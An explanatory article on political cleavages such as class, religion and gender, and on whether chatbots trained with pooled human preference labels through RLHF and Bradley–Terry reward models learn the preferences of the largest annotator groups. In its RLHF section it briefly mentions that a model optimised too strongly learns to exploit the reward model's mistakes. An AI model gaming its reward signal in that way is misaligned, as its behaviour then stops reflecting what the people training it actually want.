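# Political cleavages and pooled human feedback: whose preferences do AI systems learn?

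## What are political cleavages, and how do human preference labels train AI systems?

A political cleavage is a lasting social division, such as class or religion, that structures political conflict and voting. A preference label is one person's recorded judgement that one response from an AI system is better than another. Companies train chatbots partly on these labels, and the people who supply them, known as annotators, come from societies divided by cleavages. Developers usually pool the labels, fitting one model to everyone's judgements without recording who gave which. If churchgoers and non-religious people want different things from a chatbot, and most annotators are non-religious, a chatbot trained on the pooled labels might learn what non-religious people prefer.

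### Four historical divisions

The American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset and the Norwegian political scientist Stein Rokkan gave the classic account of cleavages in *Cleavage Structures, Party Systems, and Voter Alignments* (1967). They traced the parties of Western Europe back to two upheavals. The National Revolution, their name for the building of centralised nation-states, set the central, nation-building culture against the distinct peoples of the provinces, and the state against the church, chiefly over control of the schools. The Industrial Revolution set landed interests against industrial entrepreneurs, and owners and employers against tenants, labourers and workers.

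These conflicts lasted partly because each side built institutions around its members. Church movements isolated their supporters by running their own trade unions, sports clubs and newspapers, and socialist parties did much the same. Dutch society was divided for nearly a century into secular, orthodox Protestant and Catholic "pillars" of this kind. Lipset and Rokkan concluded that, with a few important exceptions, the party systems of the 1960s still reflected the cleavages of the 1920s. Political scientists have argued about this "freezing" claim ever since.

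The importance of the four divisions has always varied by country. Conflict between workers and employers produced working-class parties in every European country. Conflict between countryside and city produced strong farmers' parties in the Nordic countries but seldom shaped parties directly in France, Italy or Spain. A company therefore has no universal list of cleavages against which to check its annotators, because the relevant cleavages depend on the country and the decade.

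### The three-part test

Lipset and Rokkan never defined "cleavage" exactly, but later scholars settled on three requirements, which Kriesi sets out in *The transformation of cleavage politics* (1998). A cleavage needs opposed social groups, such as workers and employers. The members of those groups must be conscious of a shared identity and willing to act on it. An organisation, normally a party, must also express their scattered beliefs and values in politics. Kriesi requires all three because social divisions do not become political by themselves.

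Crulli and Emanuele (2025), in *Bringing Rokkan into the twenty-first century*, turned the test into survey questions and put them to 10,701 people in seven Western European countries in the spring of 2024. They examined eight conflicts: the four old ones and four newer ones, over job skills, immigration, LGBTQ+ rights and the environment. To pass, a conflict had to meet three conditions on at least one of its sides:

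- Most people there thought the conflict important, and the social group that theory expects on that side was more common there than in the whole sample.
- Most people there identified with the others on their side.
- Some family of parties beat the answer "No party is credible" when people said who represented them.

Six conflicts met all the conditions. The conflict between state and church met every condition except the last. Of the people who took the church's side, 53 per cent called the conflict important and 57 per cent identified with that side, but their most common answer about parties was that none was credible.

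Annotators don't need a party to compare two replies, so a division that parties no longer compete over could still show up in preference labels. For AI training, the first two parts of the test therefore matter more than the third. The survey also shows that a group and its side can overlap only loosely. Weekly churchgoers made up only 13.8 per cent of the people on the church's side, about six points more than their share of the whole sample. A company that used weekly churchgoing to identify annotators on the church's side would miss most of them.

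### Cross-cutting and reinforcing cleavages

Everyone belongs to several groups at once, and societies differ in how those groups overlap. *The Measurement of Cross-cutting Cleavages and Other Multidimensional Cleavage Structures* (Selway, 2011) illustrates this with two invented societies, Jupiter and Saturn. Each society is split evenly between two ethnic groups, Blue and Green, and evenly between two religions, Alpha and Beta.

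| Society | Blue and Alpha | Blue and Beta | Green and Alpha | Green and Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter (cross-cutting) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Saturn (reinforcing) | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

On Jupiter the two cleavages cross-cut, so knowing a person's ethnic group doesn't help you predict their religion. On Saturn they reinforce each other, and you can predict religion perfectly from ethnicity. Selway's measure of cross-cutting, one minus a standard statistic of association, is 1 for Jupiter and 0 for Saturn.

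Suppose now that a company recruits only Blue annotators. On Jupiter, its pool still splits evenly between the two religions. On Saturn, everyone in the pool is Alpha, even though the company didn't choose annotators by religion. The more cleavages reinforce each other, the more a skew on one trait skews the others.

Real societies fall somewhere between the two. Crulli and Emanuele found that the conflicts over immigration, LGBTQ+ rights and the environment overlap so much, both in who takes each side and in which parties represent them, that they form a single cleavage, separate from class.

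### Stated preferences

A stated preference is what a person says they prefer when asked. Survey answers and preference labels are both stated preferences. Neither shows what the person would choose if they had to live with the result.

Annotators judge replies to other people's messages, often for pay and under written instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They asked annotators to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted. They also wrote that their procedure fits the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and researchers, not to broader human values.

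The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists as an open question whether professional annotators follow their instructions or their own values when labeling. The more closely they follow instructions, the less it matters which side of a political cleavage they come from.

### From a comparison to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce the kinds of responses that people judged better. Developers start with a base model, a language model that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next and may continue a question instead of answering it. They first train it on example answers so that it replies like an assistant, then collect data on which responses people prefer.

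*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." One reply is religious and focuses on the strength that the user's faith can bring. Another is secular and focuses on the time that healing takes. Neither is wrong, and people who differ over religion may well differ over which is better.

A prompt is the user's message. Ouyang and colleagues used prompts that people had typed into earlier versions of their model, along with some that annotators wrote. More than 96 per cent of their data was in English.

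Next, the model writes several candidate responses to the same prompt. This step limits all the later ones. If every candidate is secular, an annotator who would have liked a religious reply cannot record that preference. In practice, when Zhang and colleagues had 21 language models write sets of four responses to everyday prompts, most sets contained no reply that leaned towards traditional values.

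An annotator then compares the candidates. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of four responses yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The contractors agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. Some projects let annotators mark how much better one response is, but Lambert notes that developers often reduce these ratings to a win or loss before training. An annotator who found the religious reply offensive then counts the same as one who thought it slightly worse.

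The labels go into a reward model, which learns to give each response a score. It is usually a language model with an altered last layer, so that it puts out a single number instead of a next word. A formula called the Bradley–Terry model connects the scores to the labels:

P(a beats b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

Here a and b are two responses to the same prompt, r(a) and r(b) are their scores, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The formula turns each score into a positive "strength", and the chance that an annotator prefers a is a's share of the two strengths combined. Equal scores give an even chance. If a scores one point higher than b, the chance is 73 per cent, and if it scores two points higher, the chance is 88 per cent. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to both changes nothing, and a score has no meaning on its own. Training adjusts the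 reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible under the formula.

The scores depend on the prompt and the response, and the formula has no term for the annotator. Suppose that 100 annotators each compare the two replies about the loss, and 70 of them choose the secular one. The best-fitting scores put the secular reply about 0.85 points ahead, because that lead gives it a 70 per cent probability of being chosen. Those labels could have come from 100 similar people who were all somewhat torn, or equally from 70 secular and 30 religious people who were all quite certain. The reward model is the same in both cases, so a disagreement between two groups can't be told apart from noise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, accordingly describes the Bradley–Terry model as only a "local approximation to a complex feedback process".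 When there are many responses, pooled scores tend to order them as a Borda count would, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average.

In the last step, the model writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts at this stage, with all the scores coming from the reward model rather than from people. They also added a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, because a model optimised too strongly for the score learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

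The weight of that penalty affects how often the model gives the reply that a minority of annotators prefers. In the simplest version of the calculation, training multiplies the odds of the secular reply over the religious one by e^(lead/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. If the model began with even odds and β is 1, it gives the secular reply 70 per cent of the time, just as the annotators did. If β is 0.25, the figure is 97 per cent, so the model rarely gives the reply that 30 per cent of annotators preferred.

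RLHF is now one part of a longer process that Lambert calls "post-training", which turns a base model into a finished product. This process also includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Some developers leave out the reward model and train directly on the pairs of preferred and rejected responses. AI systems also supply some of the labels, and the mix of human and AI labels behind the latest models is not public. But developers still use human labels and the Bradley–Terry formula. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a team at the chip maker NVIDIA trained Bradley–Terry reward models on an open collection of human labels and compared them with a newer type that writes a critique before giving a score.

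### What would have to be true

The worry that pooled labels encode the preferences of whoever supplies most of them depends on five linked steps, all of which must hold for a given cleavage.

1. Groups differ in their values. Voting is indirect evidence of this, since people with similar values can back different parties, and parties can abandon a division that people still feel.
2. They differ about AI responses. A churchgoer might prefer the secular reply when it comes from a machine, or might judge both replies on their length and clarity.
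3. The pool is unbalanced on that division. A pool with too many graduates can still hold the right share of religious people, if education and religion cross-cut.
4. Pooling passes the imbalance on. The candidate responses have to differ along the division in the first place, and the larger group's labels have to move the scores.
5. Training carries it into the model. The secular reply's lead has to survive the penalty, the other stages of post-training and whatever labels came from AI systems.

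## How strongly do class, religion, gender and moral values divide voters?

Religion and race divide American voters far more than gender does. In the UK, education divides voters about as much as religion does, and gender hardly divides them. Researchers have surveyed voters in Western democracies since the 1940s, so votes provide the longest record of how cleavage groups differ. That record is relevant to the first of the five steps, that groups differ in their values.

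In the November 2026 elections to the US House of Representatives, 78 per cent of voters with no religion backed Democrats, compared with 16 per cent of white evangelical or born-again Christians, according to *White Evangelical Support for Republicans Ticked Up Despite Blue Tsunami* (Mesa, 2026). This gap of 62 percentage points was much larger than the gap between women and men, which was about nine points.

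### Measuring the gaps

The simplest measure of a divide is the difference between two groups' vote shares for a party, as in the figures above. Journalists often report margins instead, meaning one party's lead over the other. Comparing margins makes a gap look about twice as large. In 2026, men under 30 backed Democrats by 66 per cent to 31, a margin of 35 points. Men of all ages backed them by 50 to 48, a margin of two. The margins differ by 33 points and the Democratic shares by 16.

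Both measures can mislead when traits overlap. If graduates are younger and less religious than non-graduates, part of the gap between the two groups may come from age or religion. *Demographic Divides*, a 2026 comparison of the UK and the US by the British research institute NatCen, addresses this with logistic regression, which estimates how each trait relates to the vote while holding the others constant. It looks at support for Donald Trump in the US and for either the Conservatives or Reform UK, the two main parties of the right, in the UK.

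The results are odds ratios, which divide one group's odds of supporting the right by another's. A group's odds are the chance that a voter in it supports the right divided by the chance that they don't. A ratio above 1 means that the first group in each row below is more likely to support the right.

| Groups compared | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Religious people and those with no religion | 1.82 | 4.12 |
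| People with the least education and graduates | 2.14 | 1.83 |
| Rural residents and urban or suburban residents | No clear difference | 1.98 |
| People just meeting basic expenses and those living comfortably | No clear difference | 1.64 |
| Men and women | No clear difference | 1.40 |
| Mixed, Asian or Black people and white people | No clear difference | 0.25 |

If half of non-religious Americans supported Trump, their odds of supporting him would be 1. Otherwise similar religious Americans would then have odds of 4.12, or an 80 per cent chance. The UK's ratio would raise the chance from 50 per cent to only 65. If half of American women supported Trump, the ratio for gender would give men a 58 per cent chance. The ratio of 0.25 for race is as strong as a ratio of 4 in the other direction, so race and religion matter about equally in the US.

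Religion clearly divides voters more in the US than in the UK. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 3.34 to 5.08 in the US and from 1.35 to 2.46 in the UK. On education the two intervals overlap, and NatCen's figures don't show which country's voters are more divided. The UK estimates are also less precise, so the survey could have missed a modest gender gap there.

### Class

For decades, political scientists measured class voting with the Alford index, named after the sociologist Robert Alford. It is the percentage of manual workers who vote for left-wing parties minus the percentage of non-manual workers who do. The index is 30 if 65 per cent of manual workers and 35 per cent of non-manual workers vote left, and zero if the two groups vote left at the same rate.

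In 1991 Lipset, who had co-written the classic account of cleavages, and Terry Clark reported that the index had fallen between 1947 and 1986 in Sweden, Britain, West Germany, France and the US. Critics replied that two classes were too few and that odds ratios would be a better measure. Paul Nieuwbeerta then tried the rival measures on twenty Western countries. They gave similar results, and the link between class and voting had weakened in most of the countries.

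Voters in Western democracies have come to divide partly by education. *Brahmin Left versus Merchant Right* (Gethin, Martínez-Toledano and Piketty, 2021) combines surveys from more than 300 elections in 21 of these countries between 1948 and 2020. In the 1950s and 1960s, people with low incomes and people with little education both tended to vote left. By the 2010s, people with high incomes still leaned right, but highly educated people had moved left. The paper calls the educated voters the "Brahmin left", after India's priestly caste, and the rich ones the "Merchant right".

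The change occurred in countries with very different party systems, including the two-party US and multi-party Denmark. Portugal and Ireland were the only two of the 21 countries where it had not yet happened, and their parties disagreed least over identity. Green parties and anti-immigration parties sped up the change, because green parties draw mostly educated voters and anti-immigration parties draw mostly less educated ones.

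This makes "class" an ambiguous label for an annotator. Graduates on low incomes, for example, rank high by education but low by income. If a company recruited them, both traits would tilt its annotator pool to the left, given these voting patterns.

The falling Alford index may not mean that economic interests matter less. *Class Is Not Dead*, by van der Waal, Achterberg and Houtman, argues that the index mixes two kinds of voting. In class voting, people in a weak economic position want redistribution, so they vote left. In cultural voting, people with little education tend to hold conservative views on social order and individual freedom, so they vote right. Manual workers often belong to both groups, which pulls their votes in opposite directions.

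This can distort the index. Suppose that economic interests make manual workers 30 points more likely than others to vote left, while cultural views make them 5 points less likely. The index is 25. If the two effects later grow to 35 and 25 points, the index drops to 10 even though class voting has become stronger. Van der Waal and colleagues argue that class and vote are almost unrelated in the Netherlands because class voting and cultural voting are about equally strong and cancel out.

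They tested the idea on Nieuwbeerta's own data for 1956 to 1990. Growth in cultural voting explained the weaker link between class and party, and income differences had come to matter more for how people voted.

The argument depends on treating education as a cultural trait when it explains social views. This is supported by evidence that a low level of education makes people socially conservative, while low income and job insecurity don't. But culture and economics are hard to separate. Gethin and colleagues caution that disputes over the environment, migration and schools also involve class conflicts, because a government can design each policy to favour richer or poorer people. They also suggest that less well-off voters may have come to see left-wing parties as defenders of people who did well in education, though they lacked the data to test this.

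Class also remains an identity. Crulli and Emanuele asked about eight conflicts in a seven-country survey and found that the one between workers and employers mattered most to people and shaped their identities most. They add that whether class voting has declined depends on how it is defined. Workers have probably become less likely to vote left, but different classes may still favour different parties.

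In the US, education now divides voters more than it did two years ago. Hooghe and Marks had already concluded in *How does the education cleavage stack up against classic cleavages* (2024) that education strongly divides the Republican and Democratic electorates. In the 2026 House vote, graduates backed Democrats by 28 points and people without degrees backed Republicans by two points, according to Mesa's *How Republicans got swept away by the blue tsunami in six charts* (2026). Both groups had moved towards the Democrats since 2024, but graduates had moved further. People with household incomes below $50,000 also shifted away from Republicans, according to the Associated Press' *Democrats won back support from five key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026).

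### Religion

Religion can divide voters by which church or faith they belong to (denomination) or by how religious they are (religiosity). Lipset and Rokkan described a conflict between state and church over the power of particular churches. Crulli and Emanuele suggest that in Western Europe this conflict has probably become a dispute over religiosity and moral values. On this view, a devout Catholic and a devout Protestant may now have more in common politically than either has with someone who never goes to church.

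Gethin and colleagues found that the religious divide had stayed stable or narrowed in most of the 21 countries they studied, and that religious voters were still more likely than others to support conservative parties.

The US fits the shift only in part, because denomination and race still matter a great deal there. These are the Republican shares of the 2026 House vote among four groups in Mesa's figures:

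| Group | Republican share |
|---|---|
| White evangelicals | 82% |
| White Catholics | 56% |
| All Catholics | 49% |
| Jewish voters | 31% |

White evangelicals and white Catholics are both religious, but they differ by 26 points. Catholics as a whole are less Republican than white Catholics, so Catholics are also divided by race. *Religious Groups Differ Widely in Their 2026 Midterm Preferences* (Smith, 2026) reported on a pre-election Pew Research Center survey that included 3,917 registered voters. White evangelicals and white Catholics favoured Republicans, while every other religious group large enough to analyse was evenly split or leaned Democratic.

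NatCen's ratio of 4.12 therefore averages over groups that vote very differently. A company that asked American annotators only whether they were religious would put white evangelicals and Jewish believers in the same category. It could then recruit the right number of religious people but almost no white evangelicals.

*The evolution of cleavage voting in four Western countries* (2020) distinguishes structural dealignment, in which a group shrinks, from behavioural dealignment, in which its members drift away from their usual party. Either can make a religious divide less important in an election. White evangelicals in the US look more like the first case. In exit polls, 82 per cent of them backed Republicans in both 2024 and 2026, but their share of all voters fell from 23 per cent to 17, perhaps partly because fewer people vote in midterms.

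If a group has only shrunk, its members may disagree with everyone else as much as before, but a random sample of annotators will contain fewer of them.

Small differences between these figures deserve little weight. Mesa notes that three major surveys in 2020 put Trump's support among white evangelicals at 76, 81 and 84 per cent. An eight-point error would barely affect a 62-point gap, but it could hide or double an eight-point one.

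### Gender

Besides education, gender is the only division that Gethin and colleagues found had clearly reversed. In nearly all the countries they studied, women used to vote more conservatively than men and have gradually become more likely to vote left. The paper lists several possible reasons, including the decline of religion, the economic insecurity that came with fewer marriages, and the growing number of women working in the public sector.

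The size of the gender gap in voting depends on the country. In the US, more women than men have favoured the Democratic candidate in every presidential election since 1980. In 2024, 53 per cent of women and 43 per cent of men voted for Kamala Harris, a ten-point gap. In the UK, NatCen found no link between gender and party support after accounting for other traits, although it cites evidence that women were more likely than men to back left-leaning parties in the 2017, 2019 and 2024 elections.

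The American gender gap was much the same in 2026. Half of men and 59 per cent of women voted for Democrats in the House elections, according to *Exit Poll Difference*, an unsigned spreadsheet of CNN's figures that matches published reports where the two overlap.

Young women and young men differ in how they vote only slightly more than women and men in general. In 2026, women under 30 backed Democrats by 57 points and men under 30 by 35, a 22-point gap in margin that equals about 11 points in vote share. In 2024, their margins were 24 and 3 points. Both groups moved more than 30 points towards the Democrats in two years, and the gap between them barely changed.

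The gender gap also differs by race. In the 2024 presidential election, *Exit Poll Difference* shows Harris winning 92 per cent of Black women and 77 per cent of Black men, a gap of 15 points. Among white voters, she won 46 per cent of women and 38 per cent of men, a gap of eight. The estimate for Black voters is rougher because they were a small part of the sample. Even so, Black men's support for Harris was much closer to that of Black women than to that of white men.

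Education can also divide voters more than gender does. In 2026, white women with degrees backed Democrats by 29 points, while white women without degrees backed Republicans by 16, a gap of 45 points in margin, or roughly 22 in vote share. Among white voters without degrees, men and women differed by only 12 points in margin, or about six in vote share.

If preferences about AI responses followed votes, the sizes of these voting gaps would help show which imbalances in an annotator pool matter most. If a pool that should be half men and half women were 70 per cent men, a nine-point gap between the sexes would shift its overall Democratic share by less than two points. The same imbalance between non-religious people and white evangelicals would shift it by more than 12 points.

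### Moral values

Class, religion and gender divide voters into social groups that people know they belong to, such as manual workers or Catholics. Few people would describe themselves as members of a group that values loyalty, so researchers have to measure moral values with a questionnaire and then test whether the answers predict politics.

One widely used questionnaire comes from moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others developed. The current version of the theory traces moral judgements to six basic concerns:

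- care, or avoiding harm to others
- equality of treatment and outcomes
- proportionality, or rewarding people according to their contribution
- loyalty to one's own group
- respect for authority and tradition
- purity of body and spirit

UK World Values Survey's *The moral foundations of political ideology in the UK* describes the first use of this questionnaire on a nationally representative random UK sample. People who put more weight on care and equality leaned left on economic questions, while those who put more weight on proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity leaned right. On social questions, loyalty, authority and purity went with conservative views, while care and proportionality went with liberal ones. Someone who cares strongly about proportionality is therefore likely to be right-wing on taxes and liberal on personal freedom.

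The same values predicted opinions on particular issues. People who valued care and equality more tended to support same-sex parenting and oppose Brexit. Those who valued loyalty, authority and purity more tended to support Brexit and authoritarian government.

Moral values more often narrowed the differences between ideological camps than widened them, contrary to the researchers' expectations. For example, people on the left and right who both valued proportionality differed less on immigration than the left and right did overall. The study measured ideology and opinions, not votes, so it gives no voting gap to compare with those for religion or gender. It also can't show whether values shape people's politics or whether people adopt the values of the side they already support.

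Evidence from parties suggests that voters divide more over social and cultural values than they once did. Gethin and colleagues scored how liberal or conservative each party's programme was on social and cultural questions, and compared the scores with how educated the party's voters were. The correlation rose from zero in the 1960s to nearly 0.5 in the 2010s. The link between parties' economic programmes and their voters' incomes stayed about the same.

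In *Cleavage Formation in the 21st Century*, Bornschier, Haffert and colleagues (2024) describe the result as a cleavage between universalism and particularism. It divides green and left-wing parties with progressive views on economic and cultural questions from far-right parties that defend tradition, the native population and strong authority. In their surveys of France, Germany, Switzerland and the UK, the divide rests on group identities as well as opinions. They argue that European politics looks more volatile than it is, because voters often change parties but rarely move between ideological blocs.

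### From votes to values

A group's votes can change much faster than its values probably do. Latino men favoured Republicans by eight points in the 2024 House elections and Democrats by 19 points in 2026. The two surveys used different methods, and different people turn out in midterms, so the true change may be smaller. Few voters seem to have switched parties. Mesa reports that only seven per cent of Trump's 2024 voters chose a Democrat for the House in 2026. These switchers made up about three per cent of voters, so much of the national swing must have come from changes in who voted.

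Voters also voted for reasons that had little to do with lasting values. About four in ten told pollsters they wanted to express opposition to Trump, but PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) shows that the Democratic Party was not much more popular than the Republican Party.

Opinions can also change without changing votes. White evangelicals' approval of Trump fell from 78 per cent in January 2025 to 58 per cent in autumn 2026, but their support for Republican candidates did not drop. Mesa interviewed two scholars who explain that loyalty differently. Ryan Burge thinks Republican policies match the group's views on matters such as abortion and immigration. Andrew Whitehead thinks decades of organising by the political and religious right led white evangelicals to see voting Republican as the only Christian option. The 62-point gap reflects a real difference in values if Burge is right, but part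 of it reflects attachment to a party if Whitehead is right. An annotator comparing two recipes or two condolence messages would have little reason to act on that attachment.

Opinion surveys confirm that differences in how groups vote are a poor guide to how much their attitudes differ. Education is related to voting in a similar way in the UK and the US. But when NatCen asked whether racial, ethnic and religious diversity strengthens society, graduates and the least educated differed by 34 points in the UK and 20 in the US. On whether legal same-sex marriage is good for society, the gap was 15 points in the UK and 22 in the US. NatCen found no gender gap in support for the right in Britain, although British men hold more conservative views than British women on subjects such as gender roles and abortion.

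Voting data also leave out people who don't vote. Gethin and colleagues note that in the UK and France, turnout has fallen sharply among the poorer and less educated half of the population but not among the other half. In the US, only about one in ten voters in 2026 was under 30. Annotators may well include people these surveys miss.

The most fundamental limit is that voters have to choose among a few parties, so the gap between two groups' votes depends on what the parties offer as well as on what the groups believe. In a hypothetical example, people rate from 0 to 10 how large a role they want religion to play in public life. Churchgoers average 5.5 and non-religious people 4.5, and opinions in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Everyone votes for whichever of two parties is closer to their own view.

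If the parties stand at 2 and 8, the dividing line falls at 5. About 69 per cent of churchgoers and 31 per cent of non-religious people then vote for the more religious party, so a one-point difference in values produces a 38-point gap in votes. If the parties stand at 1 and 4 and voters' values stay the same, the dividing line falls at 2.5. Nearly everyone in both groups then votes for the party at 4, and the gap shrinks to about two points.

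Gaps in preference labels depend on the candidate responses in the same way.

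## Do people's values fall into clusters that match these groups?

People's values are only loosely related to their class, religion or gender. Two Americans with the same religion, similar incomes or the same level of education disagree almost as often as two Americans picked at random.

Economists have studied this in two ways, using surveys that ask people about many values separately. One is to measure how much familiar groups, such as men and women, differ in their answers. The other is to sort people into clusters by their answers alone and then check who is in each cluster.

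### The between-group share

The usual measure comes from population genetics, where biologists call it F_ST. It is the share of all disagreement on a question that lies between groups. "Disagreement" here means the chance that two randomly chosen people give different answers:

F_ST = 1 − (average disagreement within groups / disagreement in the whole population)

The average gives larger groups more weight. F_ST is 0 if every group has the same mix of answers, because people then disagree as much within groups as in the whole population. It is 1 if the groups differ but everyone within each group gives the same answer.

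Suppose half of a population are churchgoers and half are non-religious, and 60 per cent of churchgoers and 40 per cent of non-religious people say yes to a question. Half of the whole population says yes, so two random people disagree with a probability of 0.5. Two people from the same group disagree with a probability of 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.48. F_ST is therefore 1 − 0.48/0.5 = 0.04, or 4 per cent.

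A 20-point gap thus produces a share that sounds negligible. With two equal groups and an even split overall, the between-group share is simply the square of the gap:

| Share of each group saying yes | Gap | Between-group share |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 10 points | 1% |
| 60% and 40% | 20 points | 4% |
| 70% and 30% | 40 points | 16% |
| 90% and 10% | 80 points | 64% |

The last row matches an example that *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2015) uses to explain the measure. Calculated the same way, the ten-point gap between American women and men in the 2024 presidential vote corresponds to a between-group share of about 1 per cent.

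### American groups

Desmet and Wacziarg (2018), in *The Cultural Divide*, calculated these shares from the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their attitudes since 1972. They used 76 questions on subjects such as religion, sex, free speech, crime and public spending, and compared groups along 11 cleavages: age, education, ethnicity, family income, gender, party, race, region, religion, work status and how urban their area is.

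Two randomly chosen Americans gave different answers about half the time. For every cleavage, differences between groups accounted for only about 1 to 3 per cent of that disagreement. The share was largest for education, income and religion, and smallest for gender, race and urban or rural residence.

If the groups were equal in size and differed equally on every question, shares of 1 to 3 per cent would mean gaps of about 10 to 17 points. But a low average can also come from large gaps on a few questions. If two groups differed by 40 points on six of the 76 questions and agreed on the other 70, the average share would be only 1.3 per cent. Desmet and Wacziarg did find uneven differences, with larger shares on free speech, sex and sexual orientation, and religious behaviour, and smaller ones on marriage, national spending and confidence in institutions.

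The share also shrinks when one group is small. Suppose 68 per cent of a group say yes, compared with 48 per cent of everyone else. If the group makes up a tenth of the population, the 20-point gap produces a share of 1.4 per cent instead of 4. This may partly explain why race ranks so low here even though it divides American voters about as strongly as religion does. A low share is therefore weak evidence that a minority's values are close to the majority's.

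Desmet and Wacziarg then used all 11 cleavages together to predict people's answers. The cleavages explained 15.5 per cent of the variation in 1972–73, 11.4 per cent in 1996–98 and 15.1 per cent in 2016. Most of the variation was therefore among people with similar social traits. Some of it must be noise, because people misread questions or would answer differently on another day. The cleavages therefore probably explain somewhat more of the true variation in people's views than these figures suggest.

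The decline and recovery between 1972 and 2016 came from cleavages moving in different directions. Religious groups have grown further apart since the mid-1990s. The divide between party supporters was fairly flat until the late 1990s, then grew quickly to its highest level in 2016. Differences between regions, age groups, and urban and rural residents were flat or falling.

The rise in the party divide is hard to interpret, because people can change their party to suit their values or change their values to suit their party. The same may apply to religion, since someone whose views become more liberal may stop identifying with a church.

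### Ethnic groups and countries

The 2015 study examined the same question for ethnicity in 76 countries, using the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. On average, 1.2 per cent of the disagreement within a country was between its ethnic groups. When Desmet and colleagues treated whole countries as the groups, the share was 7.4 per cent. Even in India, where ethnic groups differed most, the share was lower than that. An annotator's country therefore predicts their values better than their ethnic group does, although neither predicts them well.

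Ethnicity still predicted people's answers on 43 per cent of questions after the researchers accounted for age, sex, education and income, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. The share was 67 per cent in South Asia and 62 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa, but 31 per cent in Western Europe and 17 per cent in Latin America. The differences between ethnic groups may still be small, because a large survey can detect differences that are real but small.

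Even a small overlap between ethnicity and values can have serious consequences. Civil conflict was more likely in countries where the two overlapped more. Neither ethnic diversity nor diversity of values had a strong effect by itself.

F_ST has a known flaw when a question allows several answers. If one group splits evenly between answers A and B, and another group of the same size splits evenly between C and D, the groups have no answer in common, yet F_ST is only 33 per cent because people also disagree within each group. Desmet and colleagues therefore checked their results with a second measure that doesn't have this flaw, and it ranked the countries almost identically. On yes-or-no questions, where the flaw can't arise, the average between-group share was still about 1 per cent.

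### Sorting people by their answers

A society could still contain distinct camps that cut across every familiar group. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2023), in *Endogenous Partitions*, looked for these "values clusters" in 81 countries, using about 200 survey questions in each.

The first step was principal component analysis, which combines questions that people tend to answer in similar ways, such as belief in heaven and belief in hell. It replaces hundreds of answers with a few dimensions, starting with the one along which people vary most. In the US, that dimension is mainly religious, and the next mostly reflects trust and participation in civic life.

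They then used the k-means algorithm to divide each country's respondents into two clusters. The algorithm starts with two centre points, assigns everyone to the nearer one, and then moves each centre to the average position of its members. It repeats the last two steps until nobody changes cluster. The researchers ran it 1,000 times from different starting points and kept the result with the least disagreement inside the clusters. They measured disagreement by the squared distance between people's positions, and otherwise calculated the between-group share as before.

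On the two main dimensions, an average of 41.5 per cent of disagreement lay between the two clusters. No familiar grouping came close to this average. The table shows the between-group shares for five of them, in per cent:

| | Religion | Party | Income | Ethnicity | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 81 countries | 13.4 | 9.0 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| United States | 13.4 | 14.7 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
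| Brazil | 14.8 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Nigeria | 18.0 | 11.0 | 2.7 | 22.5 | 1.9 |
| South Korea | 41.7 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

In more than 80 per cent of countries, either religion or party matched people's values best. In Nigeria, for example, ethnicity did instead. Some of these shares are larger than the 1 to 3 per cent in the General Social Survey, probably because they cover only the two dimensions on which people differ most.

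The make-up of the clusters shows a similar pattern. In the US, about two-thirds of people fell into a more religious and conservative cluster, and the rest into a more secular and liberal one. The two clusters differed by 28 percentage points in the share of people with no religion and by 15 points in the share of men. Average income differed by only about a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale.

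The match with religion is partly circular. Three of the most heavily weighted questions in the main American dimension are about belief in God, heaven and hell, so the clusters were bound to differ in how many religious people they contained. But they also differed on other subjects. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average answers were 44 points apart on whether homosexuality is justifiable and 39 points apart on abortion, but only 11 points apart on whether hard work brings success.

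### Whether the clusters are separate camps

K-means always returns as many clusters as researchers request and chooses them to minimise disagreement within each cluster, so the figure of 41.5 per cent doesn't show that a typical country contains two camps. UCLA Anderson Review's *Cultural Polarization Isn’t New — But Its Alignment With Political Divisions Is* points out that it's no surprise such clusters do better than gender or ethnicity.

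A better test is to check what the method finds when there are no camps. Heights among adults of one sex roughly follow a bell curve, with most people near the middle. If you divide them at the average into "tall" and "short", the difference between the two groups' averages accounts for about 64 per cent of the variance in height (2/π for an exact bell curve). Yet there is no gap in heights at the dividing line, and many people in each group are almost the same height as people in the other.

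On the main dimension alone, the values clusters accounted for 68.5 per cent of disagreement on average, barely more than a bell curve would give. An even spread of people from one extreme to the other, which also has no gap in the middle, would give 75 per cent. The US, at 69 per cent, falls between the two. Ten of the 81 countries exceed 75 per cent, including Chile, Colombia, Thailand and South Korea. These countries are more likely to have separate camps, although a lopsided spread of answers can also produce a high figure.

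The same reasoning applies to two dimensions. In the US, the clusters differ almost entirely on the religious dimension, so splitting people into them removes little of the disagreement on the other dimension. This is why the American figure falls from 69 to 41 per cent. If the religious dimension followed a bell curve, the figure would be about 38 per cent.

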